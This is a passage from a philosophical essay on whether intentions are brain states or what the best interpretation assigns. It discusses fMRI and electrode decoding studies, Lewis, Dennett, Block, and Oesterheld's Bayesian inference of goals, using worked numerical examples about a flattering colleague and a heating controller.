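Neuroscientists have tried to find intentions in the brain before people act on them. Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, asked eight people to choose secretly between adding and subtracting. After a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds, two numbers appeared. Two seconds later, a screen showed the correct sum, the correct difference and two wrong answers in random positions. The participants pressed a button for their answer, which revealed whether they had chosen to add or subtract. Because they didn't know where each answer would appear, they couldn't prepare the finger movement during the delay.

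The experimenters recorded brain activity during the whole task with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. Each participant completed eight runs of 32 trials. For each run, the experimenters estimated one average pattern for the delays before adding and one for the delays before subtracting. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns into categories, on seven runs and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until they had tested it on every run. They did this for small spheres of tissue throughout the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain.

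The classifier was most accurate in the medial prefrontal cortex, where it averaged 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall activity there was about the same for both choices, so the information lay in the fine spatial pattern. Once the participants began to calculate, the classifier could no longer identify their choice from this region, but it could from another region further back. This suggests that an intention has no single location, which a realist can accept if an intention is defined by its functional role.

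The task suits the theory of plans fairly well. The participants had no reason to prefer adding, and Davidson's favourable attitude and belief would apply equally to both options, since either would satisfy the experimenter. Their choice of what to do was what differed during the delay. But the classifier sorted averages over many trials, with only 16 averages from each participant, so 71% is not the rate at which anyone could identify a single decision. It is also the highest figure from a search through many locations, and a figure selected this way tends to be higher than a fresh experiment would produce.

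A later experiment tested how early such a choice becomes detectable. *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017) describes it in a version of a paper that Soon and his colleagues published in 2013. Participants watched a stream of screens that changed every second, and could decide to add or subtract whenever they felt the urge. When they decided, they noted the letter on the screen, then did the calculation with the next two numbers. Afterwards they picked out the letter, which showed when they had decided. The analysis included 17 of the 22 people scanned, who decided 17.8 seconds into a trial on average.

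Two brain regions carried information about the choice up to four seconds before the reported decision. A classifier predicted the choice with 59.5% accuracy from a region at the front of the brain and 59.0% from one towards the back of its inner surface, compared with 50% by chance. Four seconds after the decision, accuracy reached 64.2% in a region involved in recalling arithmetic facts. Another region carried information about when the decision would come but not about what it would be. From patterns in that region, the classifier correctly identified which of five two-second steps they came from 31.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

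A brain region that only held a memory of a person's last choice could seem to predict the next one slightly better than chance, because people are bad at choosing at random and tend to alternate. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013) point out this tendency in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes*. They give the example of someone who chooses between adding (A) and subtracting (S) in the order S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S. Each occurs five times, so the sequence looks balanced, but S follows A in three cases out of five, and A follows S in three out of four. Always betting on a switch gets six of the last nine choices right, and with an even guess on the first, the expected score is 6.5 out of 10. In behavioural versions of two earlier choice experiments, a classifier that used only the previous response predicted the next one with 61.6% and 64.1% accuracy.

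Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013) then checked their own data in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*. They found that the previous choice alone predicted with 62% accuracy whether participants would add or subtract, slightly better than the brain scans had done. They caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the scans were analysed as averages over a run rather than trial by trial. The worry remains, however, since averaging can make a weak trace of the last choice easier to detect. Soon argues that leftover activity should be strongest at the start of a trial, whereas the predictive signal was absent then and emerged only as the decision approached. Lages and colleagues answer that a person may recall the last choice only when about to make the next one.

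The timing is uncertain too. Guggisberg and Mottaz (2013), in *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, describe experiments in which a misleading sound just after a movement shifted the time at which people said they had decided. They add that participants probably report when they reached a final decision, not when they began to consider the options, so the earlier stages may have been conscious. Even if the early signal is genuine, an accuracy of just under 60% fits a slight leaning towards one option at least as well as a commitment to it. The 2007 result is better evidence for the realist because the participants had already been told to choose, but Lages and colleagues find signs of the same non-random choosing in that experiment.

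### Recordings from electrodes

Electrodes implanted in the brain record the firing of nerve cells directly, though only in the few people who have them for medical or research reasons. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex coincide with the subjective onset of movement intention* describes one person with paralysis of all four limbs. An implant read activity in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement, and a device then stimulated the person's muscles to move the hand. The cells' firing largely coincided with when the person first felt the intention to move, and the two may have varied together from trial to trial. The finding comes from a single participant and concerns when an intention arises rather than which of several it is. An advantage over a scan is that the recorded activity was a cause of the movement and not just a sign that one was coming, because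 the experimenters had wired it to the hand.

Brain activity that occurs when someone intends an action might only represent the action, in which case it could also occur when she watches somebody else perform it. A realist needs to compare the two cases, because a state that is the same in the actor and the spectator lacks the role of an intention. *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions in Human Posterior Parietal and Motor Cortex* reports such a comparison in two paralysed participants, who both intended and watched videos of 12 actions. The actions varied by hand (left or right), type (lifting, sliding or rotating) and direction (one of two). In one participant, the electrodes picked up 421 units (single cells or small clusters) in the motor cortex and 326 in the parietal cortex, which is further back. As the title indicates, the coding of actions depended on context.

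### The problem of the labels

All these decoders learn from labeled examples. In the 2007 experiment, the experimenters labeled a brain pattern "adding" because the participant later pressed the button for the correct sum. Haynes told Live Science, in *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions*, that researchers have to observe people thinking different kinds of thoughts before they can tell which patterns go with them. A critic can object that the experimenters identify intentions in the ordinary way, from what people say and do, and the classifier then finds brain patterns that correlate with those labels, so the experiment does not discover intentions in the brain. The same objection applies to probes trained on the internal states of language models.

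The objection matters most where true and professed intentions differ. Suppose someone scanned the colleague while she gave a hundred compliments, and asked her after each whether she had meant to encourage or to gain a favour. If she deceives herself about her motives, a classifier trained on her answers will learn to predict what she says her intentions were. It could predict 95% of her answers correctly and still be wrong about her intentions most of the time.

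Realists can reply that labels are needed to identify a state but do not create it. People first judged thermometers by whether they rose when things felt warmer, and later used them to correct those feelings. For example, a cellar that feels cool in summer and warm in winter has nearly the same temperature all year. The feelings were rough labels, but thermometers measured something real that explained both the feelings and their errors. A decoder trained on the colleague's clearest cases might similarly be used to correct her account of the doubtful ones.

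The reply is stronger because the labels could have failed to match anything. If the eight participants had been in the same state during the delay whichever task they had chosen, no labelling would have let the classifier succeed reliably on runs it had not seen. The labels also don't have to come from reports or movements. In *Stability of motor representations after paralysis*, a paralysed participant tried to bend whichever finger a written cue named. No finger moved, and the experimenters trained their classifier on the cue and the firing of about 96 nerve cells per session. They still had to start by attributing an intention to her, since they assumed that she was trying to follow the cue, but nobody would seriously doubt that assumption.

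The realist still needs evidence that the state plays a causal role. A pattern that accompanies adding might be a by-product of the choice, and Soon grants that scans of this kind are not direct evidence that the activity causes the decision. To show that a state *is* the intention to add, researchers would want to change it and see the person subtract. They would also want to find that it persists despite distractions and guides the search for means, as Bratman's account requires. Calling the state an intention would then no longer depend on its original labels, because its effects would justify the name.

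For the colleague, even the first step of finding clear cases of each intention is difficult. Adding and subtracting lead to different answers on a screen, but praise given to encourage you and praise given to win your vote may be word for word the same. To tell them apart, someone would have to consider whom she praises, when she stops, what she says elsewhere and what else she seems to want, and then judge which motive makes the best sense of it all. The realist regards this judgement as a way of finding the state that settles which intention she has. But a state of her brain may count as the intention to win your vote only because interpreting it that way makes the best sense of her.

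## Intentions as what the best interpretation of the system assigns

According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs and goals that the best interpretation of it assigns. If the best interpretation of the colleague includes an intention to win your vote, she has that intention, and nothing else has to be true of her. An interpretationist must therefore explain what makes one interpretation better than another. The best-known explanations come from David Lewis and Daniel Dennett.

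### Solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means by his words, starting from complete knowledge of him as a physical system. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and how all these things depend on one another. We know that his fingers move along certain paths with certain forces, but not yet that he is signing a cheque.

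Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind. The all-knowing investigator is a way to dramatise this question, not a proposed method of research. Lewis assumed that two Karls who were physically alike could not differ in what they believe, desire or mean. This is supervenience applied to a single person, so it excludes hidden further facts from the start.

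A solution has to roughly satisfy six principles, which Lewis drew from our common-sense theory of persons. Under the Principle of Charity, we should represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, by our own standards, given the life he has led. If his evidence was misleading, we should ascribe to him the errors we would have made in his place. Under the Rationalization Principle, we should ascribe beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis expressed this in terms of expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable Karl thinks they are. The expected utility of what Karl does at a given moment should be at least as high as that of anything else he could do.

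The other principles concern language. Karl and the people he talks to should generally try to speak the truth and expect the same of each other. The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy. And his attitudes should be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

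### Two interpretations of the praise

Suppose the colleague praises you several times before the committee votes and never afterwards. On one interpretation, she wants your vote. Winning it has a utility of 10 for her, the effort of praising you has a utility of −1, and she thinks praise will raise her chance of winning it from 0.3 to 0.5. Praise has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, and silence has 0.3 × 10 = 3. On another interpretation, she wants to encourage you. Your feeling encouraged has a utility of 5 for her, the effort again has a utility of −1, and she thinks praise will raise the chance that you feel encouraged from 0.2 to 0.6. Praise has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2, and silence has 0.2 × 5 = 1.

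Both interpretations make it rational for her to praise you before the committee votes. After the vote, praise can no longer gain her anything on the vote interpretation, so its expected utility is −1, compared with 0 for silence, and she should stop. On the encouragement interpretation, the expected utilities stay the same, so she should continue. Since she stops, the vote interpretation makes better sense of her behavior.

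Someone could defend the encouragement interpretation by adding that she believes praise stops encouraging people once a committee has voted, which would make her later silence rational too. Charity counts against this, because nothing in her life has given her a reason to believe something so odd. Rationalization alone would have allowed the added belief, but we still need that principle because we could learn little from Charity alone about why she praised you.

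The colleague's own account of her motives has no special authority, so the best interpretation can assign her different motives from the ones she reports. If she says that she only wanted to encourage you, this would normally be good evidence, but someone who was after your vote would have a reason to say the same. Lewis preferred to interpret all of Karl's behaviour first, treating his speech as more behaviour to explain, and then work out what his words mean.

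Lewis originally assigned only beliefs and desires, hoping that all other attitudes would turn out to be patterns of these. If Bratman is right that an intention involves a commitment, wanting your vote and believing that praise would help are not enough for an intention. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, which defends Lewis by drawing on his later papers and letters, shows that he later treated intentions separately. Beliefs and desires that favour raising one's hand should typically cause an intention to raise it, and that intention should typically cause the hand to go up.

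### Dennett's three stances

Dennett started with how we predict what a system will do. You could predict a chess computer's next move from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, which is the *physical stance*, or from how its makers designed it to function, which is the *design stance*. In practice the machine is far too complicated for either, so you take the *intentional stance* and treat it as a rational opponent that knows the position and wants to win. You then expect it to make a good move.

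All three stances work for the heating controller. An engineer can trace the current through its circuits, rely on the manual, or say that the controller wants the room at 20°C and believes it is colder. The intentional stance adds almost nothing, because the manual already gives the same prediction in a sentence. The colleague has no manual, and nobody can compute her behaviour from her particles, but you can still use the intentional stance to predict that she will be pleasant to you until Friday.

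In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett claimed that this kind of success is all there is to having beliefs. Byrne's critical study *Interpretivism* quotes his formula: to really believe something is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts, and whose best, "most predictive", interpretation includes that belief.

Dennett argued that the intentional stance is more than a convenience for creatures who are bad at physics. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they can predict everything people do, including the day's closing prices on Wall Street, without ever thinking of anyone as wanting or believing something. In his view, they would still be missing something real. A stockbroker can place the same order through countless different movements of the fingers or vocal cords, and any of them would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who could not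 see what these movements have in common would not understand why the differences between them do not matter.

The colleague might likewise praise you in the corridor, send a warm email, laugh at your jokes or bring you coffee. These actions have little in common physically, but they are all ways of winning your vote. If you were not at work that day, you could guess that she would write to you instead, while the Martians would have to recalculate trillions of particles to discover it.

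### Patterns that shorten a description

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. The description may contain mistakes, provided that it is still shorter with the corrections included.

Suppose a log records 1,000 of the colleague's conversations, with a 1 if she praised the other person and a 0 if she did not. Listing every entry takes 1,000 binary digits. If we already know who had a vote on a post she wanted, we can try the rule "she praises exactly those people". Suppose the rule takes 100 digits to state and fails in 20 conversations. Ten digits are enough to identify any one conversation, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so listing the exceptions takes 200 digits and the whole description takes 300. The pattern is real because this description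 is shorter than the full list, even though the rule is sometimes wrong. With 90 exceptions, the description would take 100 + 900 = 1,000 digits, and the rule would save nothing.

Dennett also used Conway's Game of Life, the cellular system Oesterheld chose to show how unclear it is which things in a physical world are agents. A "glider" in this system is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Gliders are not part of the definition of the cells or of the rule that updates them, but anyone who notices one can predict where it will be after 400 steps without updating a single cell. Enthusiasts have built computers out of such patterns, and Dennett pointed out that one of these could play chess, so an observer could predict the behaviour of a vast array of cells by asking what a good player would do. If goals are patterns in this sense,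 a world made only of cells and a rule can contain goals, and Oesterheld's separateness premise is false.

### Where Lewis and Dennett disagree

Suppose someone finds a second rule for the log, that the colleague praises people with a vote and also senior people who are in a good mood. This rule takes 200 digits to state but has only 10 exceptions, so the whole description again comes to 300 digits. The two rules imply different aims, and different predictions about how she will treat a cheerful senior visitor who has no vote. Dennett held that when two interpretations are equally good in this way, there may be no deeper fact about which one describes what she really wants. He was following Quine, who had argued that the facts can fail to determine what a speaker's words mean.

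Lewis was less willing to accept such ties. He agreed that if no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and he gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refused to believe that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, this would only show that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this view his "credo", admitting that it was a matter of faith. He expected that the physical facts normally fix one answer.

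They also disagree about what lies inside the system. Lewis called himself a "robust realist" about beliefs and desires, and Elliott argues against reading him as holding that Karl's attitudes are simply whatever makes the best sense of Karl's behaviour. On Lewis's considered view, the principles describe the roles that inner states typically play in people like Karl, and Karl's attitudes are whichever of those states he is actually in.

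The difference shows up in unusual cases. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares Karl to a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state generally does in 58Cs. If one 58C has a factory defect, the same state may do something else in it, but we would still say it has that number in the register. Similarly, the colleague might be in the state that makes most people flatter those with a vote, while a quirk of her brain makes her insult them instead. If she is exceptional enough, she could intend to win your vote even though no interpretation of her behaviour alone would suggest it.

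Lewis's version is therefore close to inner-state realism, and it can keep Davidson's distinction between a reason the colleague had and the reason she acted on. If her kindness would have produced the same compliment a moment later, the two motives predict almost the same behaviour, so Dennett's test gives little reason to prefer either as the explanation. Lewis can say that one of the two states caused the compliment, but he has to assume that brains contain states with roughly the right roles, whereas Dennett needs only the pattern in her behaviour.

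### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block described the standard counterexample to such views in a 1981 paper, "Psychologism and Behaviorism". In his example, programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour, which is an enormous but finite number. When you type a remark, their machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. When you reply, it finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block judged that it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because it only searches a list.

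Christopher Peacocke imagined a similar case, which Byrne discusses, where a computer on Mars controls a human body without a brain. The computer uses a vast list of what a typical human would do given each possible history and stimulus. Peacocke held that the body has no beliefs or desires. Byrne thinks this verdict is debatable, and he adds that Mars is a distraction, since shrinking the computer and putting it inside the skull should make no difference. A copy of the colleague that ran on such a list would flatter you, avoid annoying you and lose interest after the vote, so the interpretation that best predicts its behavior would include the intention to win your vote.

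One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If a user can make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the list has to cover 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything we meet that behaves like the colleague must therefore work in a more compact way. This is a good reason to trust the intentional stance in practice, but it is not enough to defend the claim that predictability is *all there is* to having beliefs, because that claim should hold for imaginary machines as well.

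Interpretationists can also let the interpreter look inside a system and disqualify it if it is a hollow shell or a list, but they would then have to say which mechanisms disqualify a system and why. Lewis seems better placed to explain this, since he requires inner states with the right causes and effects. But Elliott reports that Lewis preferred to treat a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as a single state, because common sense doesn't settle how it divides into parts. The machine's current place in its list is a single state of this kind, since each new input moves it to another place and each place produces behaviour. To exclude the machine, a follower of Lewis would probably have to require separate states for separate beliefs, so that the colleague's belief that you have a vote could combine with different desires at different times.

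### Whose interpretation counts

If the best interpretation determines what the colleague intends, one question is who does the interpreting. Byrne attacks the claim that someone believes a thing if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to say so. He attributes this claim to both Dennett and Davidson, though they have different interpreters in mind. Dennett's observes unseen and applies our everyday methods without error. Davidson's starts from scratch, like a scientist in a completely unfamiliar land.

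Some believers could have beliefs that an onlooker could not discover. One might give off rays that confuse anybody nearby. Another might have extraordinary senses and believe, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is watching him. As soon as an interpreter watched him, he would notice and give up the belief, so no such interpreter could discover it.

These cases are far-fetched, but Byrne's next one is ordinary. You are walking through a forest, deep in thought, when you glimpse a rabbit in the grass. You forget it before you get home. You certainly believed for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead, but you behaved exactly as you would have if you had missed it. If you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, you would have told him about it. An interpreter would have to know this to discover the belief, and even careful ordinary interpreters don't have a complete list of what people would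 have done. Similarly, the colleague could form an intention to flatter you and drop it a minute later, before she has a chance to act on it.

Byrne also considers the weaker claim that whatever an ideal interpreter attributes is true, even if she misses some things. This fails because even the most obvious attributions can be wrong. A man who thinks the cup he is looking at is an illusion meant to trick him might still say that it is there and reach for it when the tea is ready, because he doesn't want to show that he has noticed the trick. The obvious attribution, that he believes there is a cup, would then be false.

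These objections show that the truth about the colleague does not depend on any person's verdict. They are much weaker against a view that does not need an interpreter. Lewis's investigator is only a device, as Byrne himself recognises, and the physical facts the investigator starts from already include what Karl would have done if he had met the hunter. Dennett's 1991 test does not need an interpreter either, because a shorter description can exist without anyone finding it.

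Lewis faces a related question, because Charity refers to what *we* think Karl ought to believe and desire, and people with different beliefs and values would apply it differently. Lewis replied by asking whether we should go by an opinion that we don't hold. He also suggested a more careful version, according to which Karl and we share roughly the same way of learning from evidence and the same basic values, and differ mainly because our lives have differed. This version helps with the colleague, who presumably wants the post for familiar reasons, but it would help less with a creature whose basic values were nothing like ours.

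### The two Karls and the emerald

In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci ask whether rationality can fix anyone's attitudes at all. They target the view that the correct interpretation of Karl makes his beliefs as rational as possible given his evidence, and his actions as rational as possible given his beliefs and desires. They pose a dilemma based on philosophers' disagreement over whether a body of evidence permits exactly one rational response or can permit several.

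Suppose the same evidence can permit several rational attitudes. Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry, and it is equally rational for him to believe that the next one will be green or to suspend judgement. Imagine a bold Karl who believes it and a cautious Karl who suspends judgement. Both go looking for the emerald, the bold Karl because he loves green emeralds and the cautious Karl partly because he loves blue ones and thinks this one might be blue. Buchanan and Dogramaci think it possible that the two have the same evidence and would act alike in every relevant situation. If so, nothing in the theory explains why their beliefs differ.

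Suppose instead that evidence permits only one response, so Karl's evidence settles which beliefs to assign to him. Whatever he does, we can add desires that his actions would satisfy if those beliefs were true. We would therefore have to interpret him as perfectly rational, but nobody is. If the colleague went on flattering you out of habit for a month after the vote, we would have to find some desire that made it sensible. A defender could avoid this by holding that many desires are irrational in themselves. The usual example is wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake, but Buchanan and Dogramaci doubt that there are many others.

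Elliott replies that Lewis never told us to make Karl as rational as possible. According to common sense, people are roughly rational and make mistakes, so an interpretation that makes someone perfectly rational is bad. This answers the second half of the dilemma, although Lewis didn't say exactly how much irrationality is normal.

The half of the objection about the two Karls is harder to answer. Elliott stresses that, for Lewis, an interpretation must also fit what someone would do after learning other things. A bold Karl should accept some bets on green that a cautious Karl would refuse, unless their desires differ in a way that exactly cancels the effect. Buchanan and Dogramaci think that desires can always be adjusted like this. Their objection therefore succeeds only if two people can differ in what they believe without differing in anything they would ever do. Followers of Lewis have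 reason to deny that. They can say that if the two men would always act alike, and are alike inside, they have the same attitudes.

### What preferences leave open

In decision theory, a *representation theorem* states that if someone's preferences satisfy certain conditions, there are probabilities and utilities that reproduce those preferences through expected utility. If the colleague's choices reveal her preferences, we might be able to use the theorem to work out her beliefs and her desires separately. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that no existing theorem allows this.

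The theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory rests on fairly modest assumptions, but it does not yield a unique answer. The following invented figures show why. The three candidates for the post are the colleague, her friend and her rival, and the scale is set so that the colleague's average utility is 0.

| Interpretation | | She gets the post | Her friend gets it | Her rival gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
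| Modest | Probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| | Utility | 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Confident | Probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | Utility | 1 | 0 | −1.33 |

Multiplying each probability by its utility gives 0.4, 0 and −0.4 on both interpretations. In Jeffrey's theory, the utility of learning that one of two candidates will get the post is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For "my friend or I", this is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 on the modest interpretation and 0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 0.57 on the confident one. On both, "my friend or I" is worse news for her than "I will get it" and better news than "my friend will get it". The other combinations are also in the same order on both. Yet she thinks her friend is more likely to succeed than she is on the modest interpretation, and less likely on the confident one. The same kind of rescaling works for larger sets of possibilities, unless there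 is no limit to how good or bad things can be for her.

Stronger theorems avoid this but have other problems. Leonard Savage's theorem requires preferences about actions that have the same consequence whatever the world is like. For example, one such action would have to leave humanity in the same condition whether or not a meteorite wipes it out. No real person has preferences like these, and no choice could reveal them. James Joyce adds facts about which of two claims a person finds more likely, but the interpreter was supposed to discover those facts. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that choosing between actual meals would not show which of these statements someone would rather hear.

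Elliott answers that Lewis never relied on representation theorems. Karl's attitudes also have to fit his evidence and be reasonable for someone with his life, so his preferences alone do not have to determine them. If the colleague has lost three earlier contests to her friend, the modest interpretation is more plausible. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate this answer and object that, to apply Charity, the interpreter must already know what the colleague took her evidence to be and what she believed beforehand. Elliott thinks the interpreter does not need to know either in advance, because we solve for experiences, beliefs and desires together, like simultaneous equations.

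The reply shows that the theory is not circular, but simultaneous equations can have many solutions. Lewis only sketched his principles, so nobody can yet show that they leave just one solution. If there is a definite fact about which candidate the colleague thinks more likely, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume, then a theory that leaves this open is incomplete. Dennett, whom they set aside and read as an anti-realist about such facts, could accept that both rows of the table describe her equally well.

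### Whether experience has to come first

In reply, Elliott treats experiences as one more unknown to solve for. In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, Pautz (2021) keeps much of Lewis's account of belief and desire, but argues that experiences must be settled first and must help to fix what a person's thoughts are about.

Pautz imagines a planet where every object is either black with a red core or white with a green core. Nobody can open the objects, and a very fast chemical process keeps the surface and core colours paired. When Karl looks at a black object, his brain state depends on both the black surface and the red core. The physical connections don't settle which colour he is seeing, and it seems that nothing Karl could do would settle it either. Pautz finds it incoherent to suppose there is no fact about whether Karl's experience is blackish or reddish. He concludes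 that being conscious of a colour is not the same as any physical relation to it. Brain states may still give rise to the experience, and he leaves open whether they do so necessarily, as a physicalist would say, or only contingently, as a dualist would.

Pautz also appeals to experience to argue that inner symbols alone don't fix what someone wants. In his example, a starving man without language tastes vanilla ice cream for the first time and devours it. For ten seconds, the symbols in his brain that stand for "good" swap places with those that stand for "disgusting", but his experience and behaviour stay the same. If the symbols fixed his attitudes, he would briefly believe that the ice cream was disgusting and want it anyway. Pautz thinks it obvious that the man goes on enjoying something he believes to be good. By the same reasoning, a momentary swap of symbols in the colleague's brain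 would not turn flattery into encouragement if it changed nothing else.

The ice cream case supports interpretationism about desires whether or not experience comes first, because the man's unchanged behaviour would lead to the same verdict. The coloured planet is a stronger argument for Pautz's own view, but it depends on the conviction that experience is always determinate, and few people have the same conviction about motives. Even if there is always a definite fact about how your face looks to the colleague when she praises you, there may be none about whether she is mainly being kind. Fixing her experience also doesn't decide between the modest and the confident interpretation, unless her evidence happens to favour one. Oesterheld's probabilistic version of the intentional stance doesn't require anyone to choose, because it gives each candidate utility function a probability.

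## Goals as hypotheses that explain a physical structure

Oesterheld treats a physical object as data and calculates how well each possible goal would explain it. He does this to formalise preference utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. A purely physical description of the world doesn't include who has preferences or what they are, so he has to infer both.

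### A world of cells

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state together by a fixed rule. Each cell of the square grid is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Three live cells in a horizontal row, with only dead cells around them, become a vertical row after one step. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, the end cells have one each and die, and the cells just above and below the middle have three each and come alive. After another step the row is horizontal again.

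Oesterheld's cellular systems are a little more general than cellular automata, since the cells need not form a grid and the rule may depend on more than a cell's neighbours. He mentions proposals that our universe is a cellular automaton, but he uses cellular systems mainly because they are easy to work with.

A structure records only the states of some of these cells at one time. Ten two-state cells allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 structures, and a heating controller would need vastly more cells. Utility functions score entire histories of the world, so scoring a structure also requires knowing the rule and the surroundings. For example, a controller keeps a room warm if it is wired to a boiler, but not if it is sitting on a shelf.

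The definition of a structure also leaves open where the controller ends. The controller plus half a brick from the wall is a structure too. Oesterheld accepts every structure as a candidate and expects that for pointless ones, only constant utility functions will get a high probability. These functions give all histories the same number, so they express no preference and make no difference when he compares histories. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also ask when a physical system counts as an agent. They point out that we may first have to explain how to pick a candidate system out of the universe, but set this problem aside by starting from a machine with known inputs and outputs.

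### Bayes' theorem and an imaginary chooser

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis after new data. Suppose that before your talk you think there is a 0.2 chance that the colleague is after your vote. This is the *prior*. The *likelihoods* are the probabilities that she will praise you under each hypothesis, say 0.9 if she is after your vote and 0.3 if she isn't. Then she praises you. The prior probability that she is after your vote and praises you was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that she isn't after it and praises you was 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. One of these two things has happened, so the probability that she is after your vote is now 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. This is the *posterior*.

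Oesterheld applies the theorem to a utility function *u* and a structure *str*:

*P*(*u* | *str*) = *P*(*str* | *u*) × *P*(*u*) ÷ *P*(*str*)

The left-hand side is the posterior probability that the structure has the goal *u*. The right-hand side contains the likelihood, the prior, and the total probability of the structure. If exactly one of the possible goals is correct, this total is the sum of *P*(*str* | *u*) × *P*(*u*) over all goals, and the posteriors add up to 1.

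The likelihood needs explaining, because a goal does not usually produce an object. Oesterheld treats the statement that *u* is the structure's goal as equivalent to the statement that somebody who wanted to maximise *u* chose the structure. The second statement describes a process that could have generated the data, so the likelihood is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wants *u* would pick this structure out of all those that could occupy the same cells. Nobody has to have made such a choice, which leaves open what a probability about an imaginary chooser measures.

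Oesterheld motivates the formula by imagining that we come across a very odd organism. We could put it in various environments and watch its effects. If some quantity rises wherever we put it, raising that quantity looks like one of its preferences. But some quantities, such as entropy (a measure of physical disorder), rise almost everywhere anyway, so we don't conclude that the organism wants more of them. We would also be suspicious of a very complicated or specific goal, however well it fitted the organism's behavior.

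Oesterheld handles this last suspicion through the prior, and suggests using Ray Solomonoff's. In Solomonoff's prior, each hypothesis is a computer program written in as few binary digits as possible. If the shortest program has ℓ digits, the hypothesis gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra digit halves the weight. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. It gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions, regardless of how sensible or decent the goals are. Oesterheld explicitly does not want the prior to exclude "evil" or "banal" utility functions.

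### The controller worked through

Suppose ten devices could fill the controller's slot on the wall, but only one of them holds the room at 20°C, and we find that one in the slot. We consider four goals, with invented description lengths of three, two, one and ten bits.

| Goal | Prior weight | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 20°C | 1/8 | 0.91 | 0.1138 | 0.60 |
| Raise entropy | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.0250 | 0.13 |
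| No preference | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.0500 | 0.26 |
| Have exactly this device here | 1/1024 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.005 |

A chooser who wants the room at 20°C picks the right device with probability 0.91 and each of the other nine by mistake with probability 0.01. Someone who wants more entropy picks each device with probability 0.1, assuming that all ten raise it about equally, and so does someone with no preference. A chooser who wants exactly this device is certain to pick it, if we generously assume that this chooser never makes mistakes. The products of prior and likelihood add up to about 0.19, and dividing each by this sum gives the posteriors. The prior weights add up to slightly less than 1, but only their ratios affect the result.

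"Raise entropy" starts with twice the prior weight of "hold 20°C" but ends with less than a quarter of its posterior probability. Every device that could have been in the slot would raise entropy, so finding the controller there is no evidence for that goal over having no preference. If all ten devices held the room at 20°C, the same would be true of "hold 20°C". Its likelihood would fall to 0.1 and its posterior to about 0.14, which is its share of the prior weight among these four goals. The evidence for a goal therefore depends on what else could have been in the slot, which we can't learn by inspecting the controller alone.

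The made-to-fit goal explains the controller perfectly, but its likelihood is only about a tenth higher than that of "hold 20°C", and its prior weight is 128 times lower because describing it requires a blueprint of the device. A different device would need a different blueprint. Without the penalty for longer descriptions, a goal of this kind would beat every other explanation of every object.

The prior can also change which goal is most probable. If we describe the goals in a programming language with no word for temperature, "hold 20°C" might take six digits instead of three. Its prior weight then falls from 1/8 to 1/64, and its posterior falls from 0.60 to about 0.16, below the 0.55 for "no preference". When only ten devices could fill the slot, the evidence can favour a goal over having no preference by at most a factor of ten, and the three extra digits reduce the goal's prior weight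 by a factor of eight. If a hundred devices could fill the slot and still only one held 20°C, the posterior would be about 0.93 with the original weight and 0.63 with the reduced one.

### How people infer goals from movement

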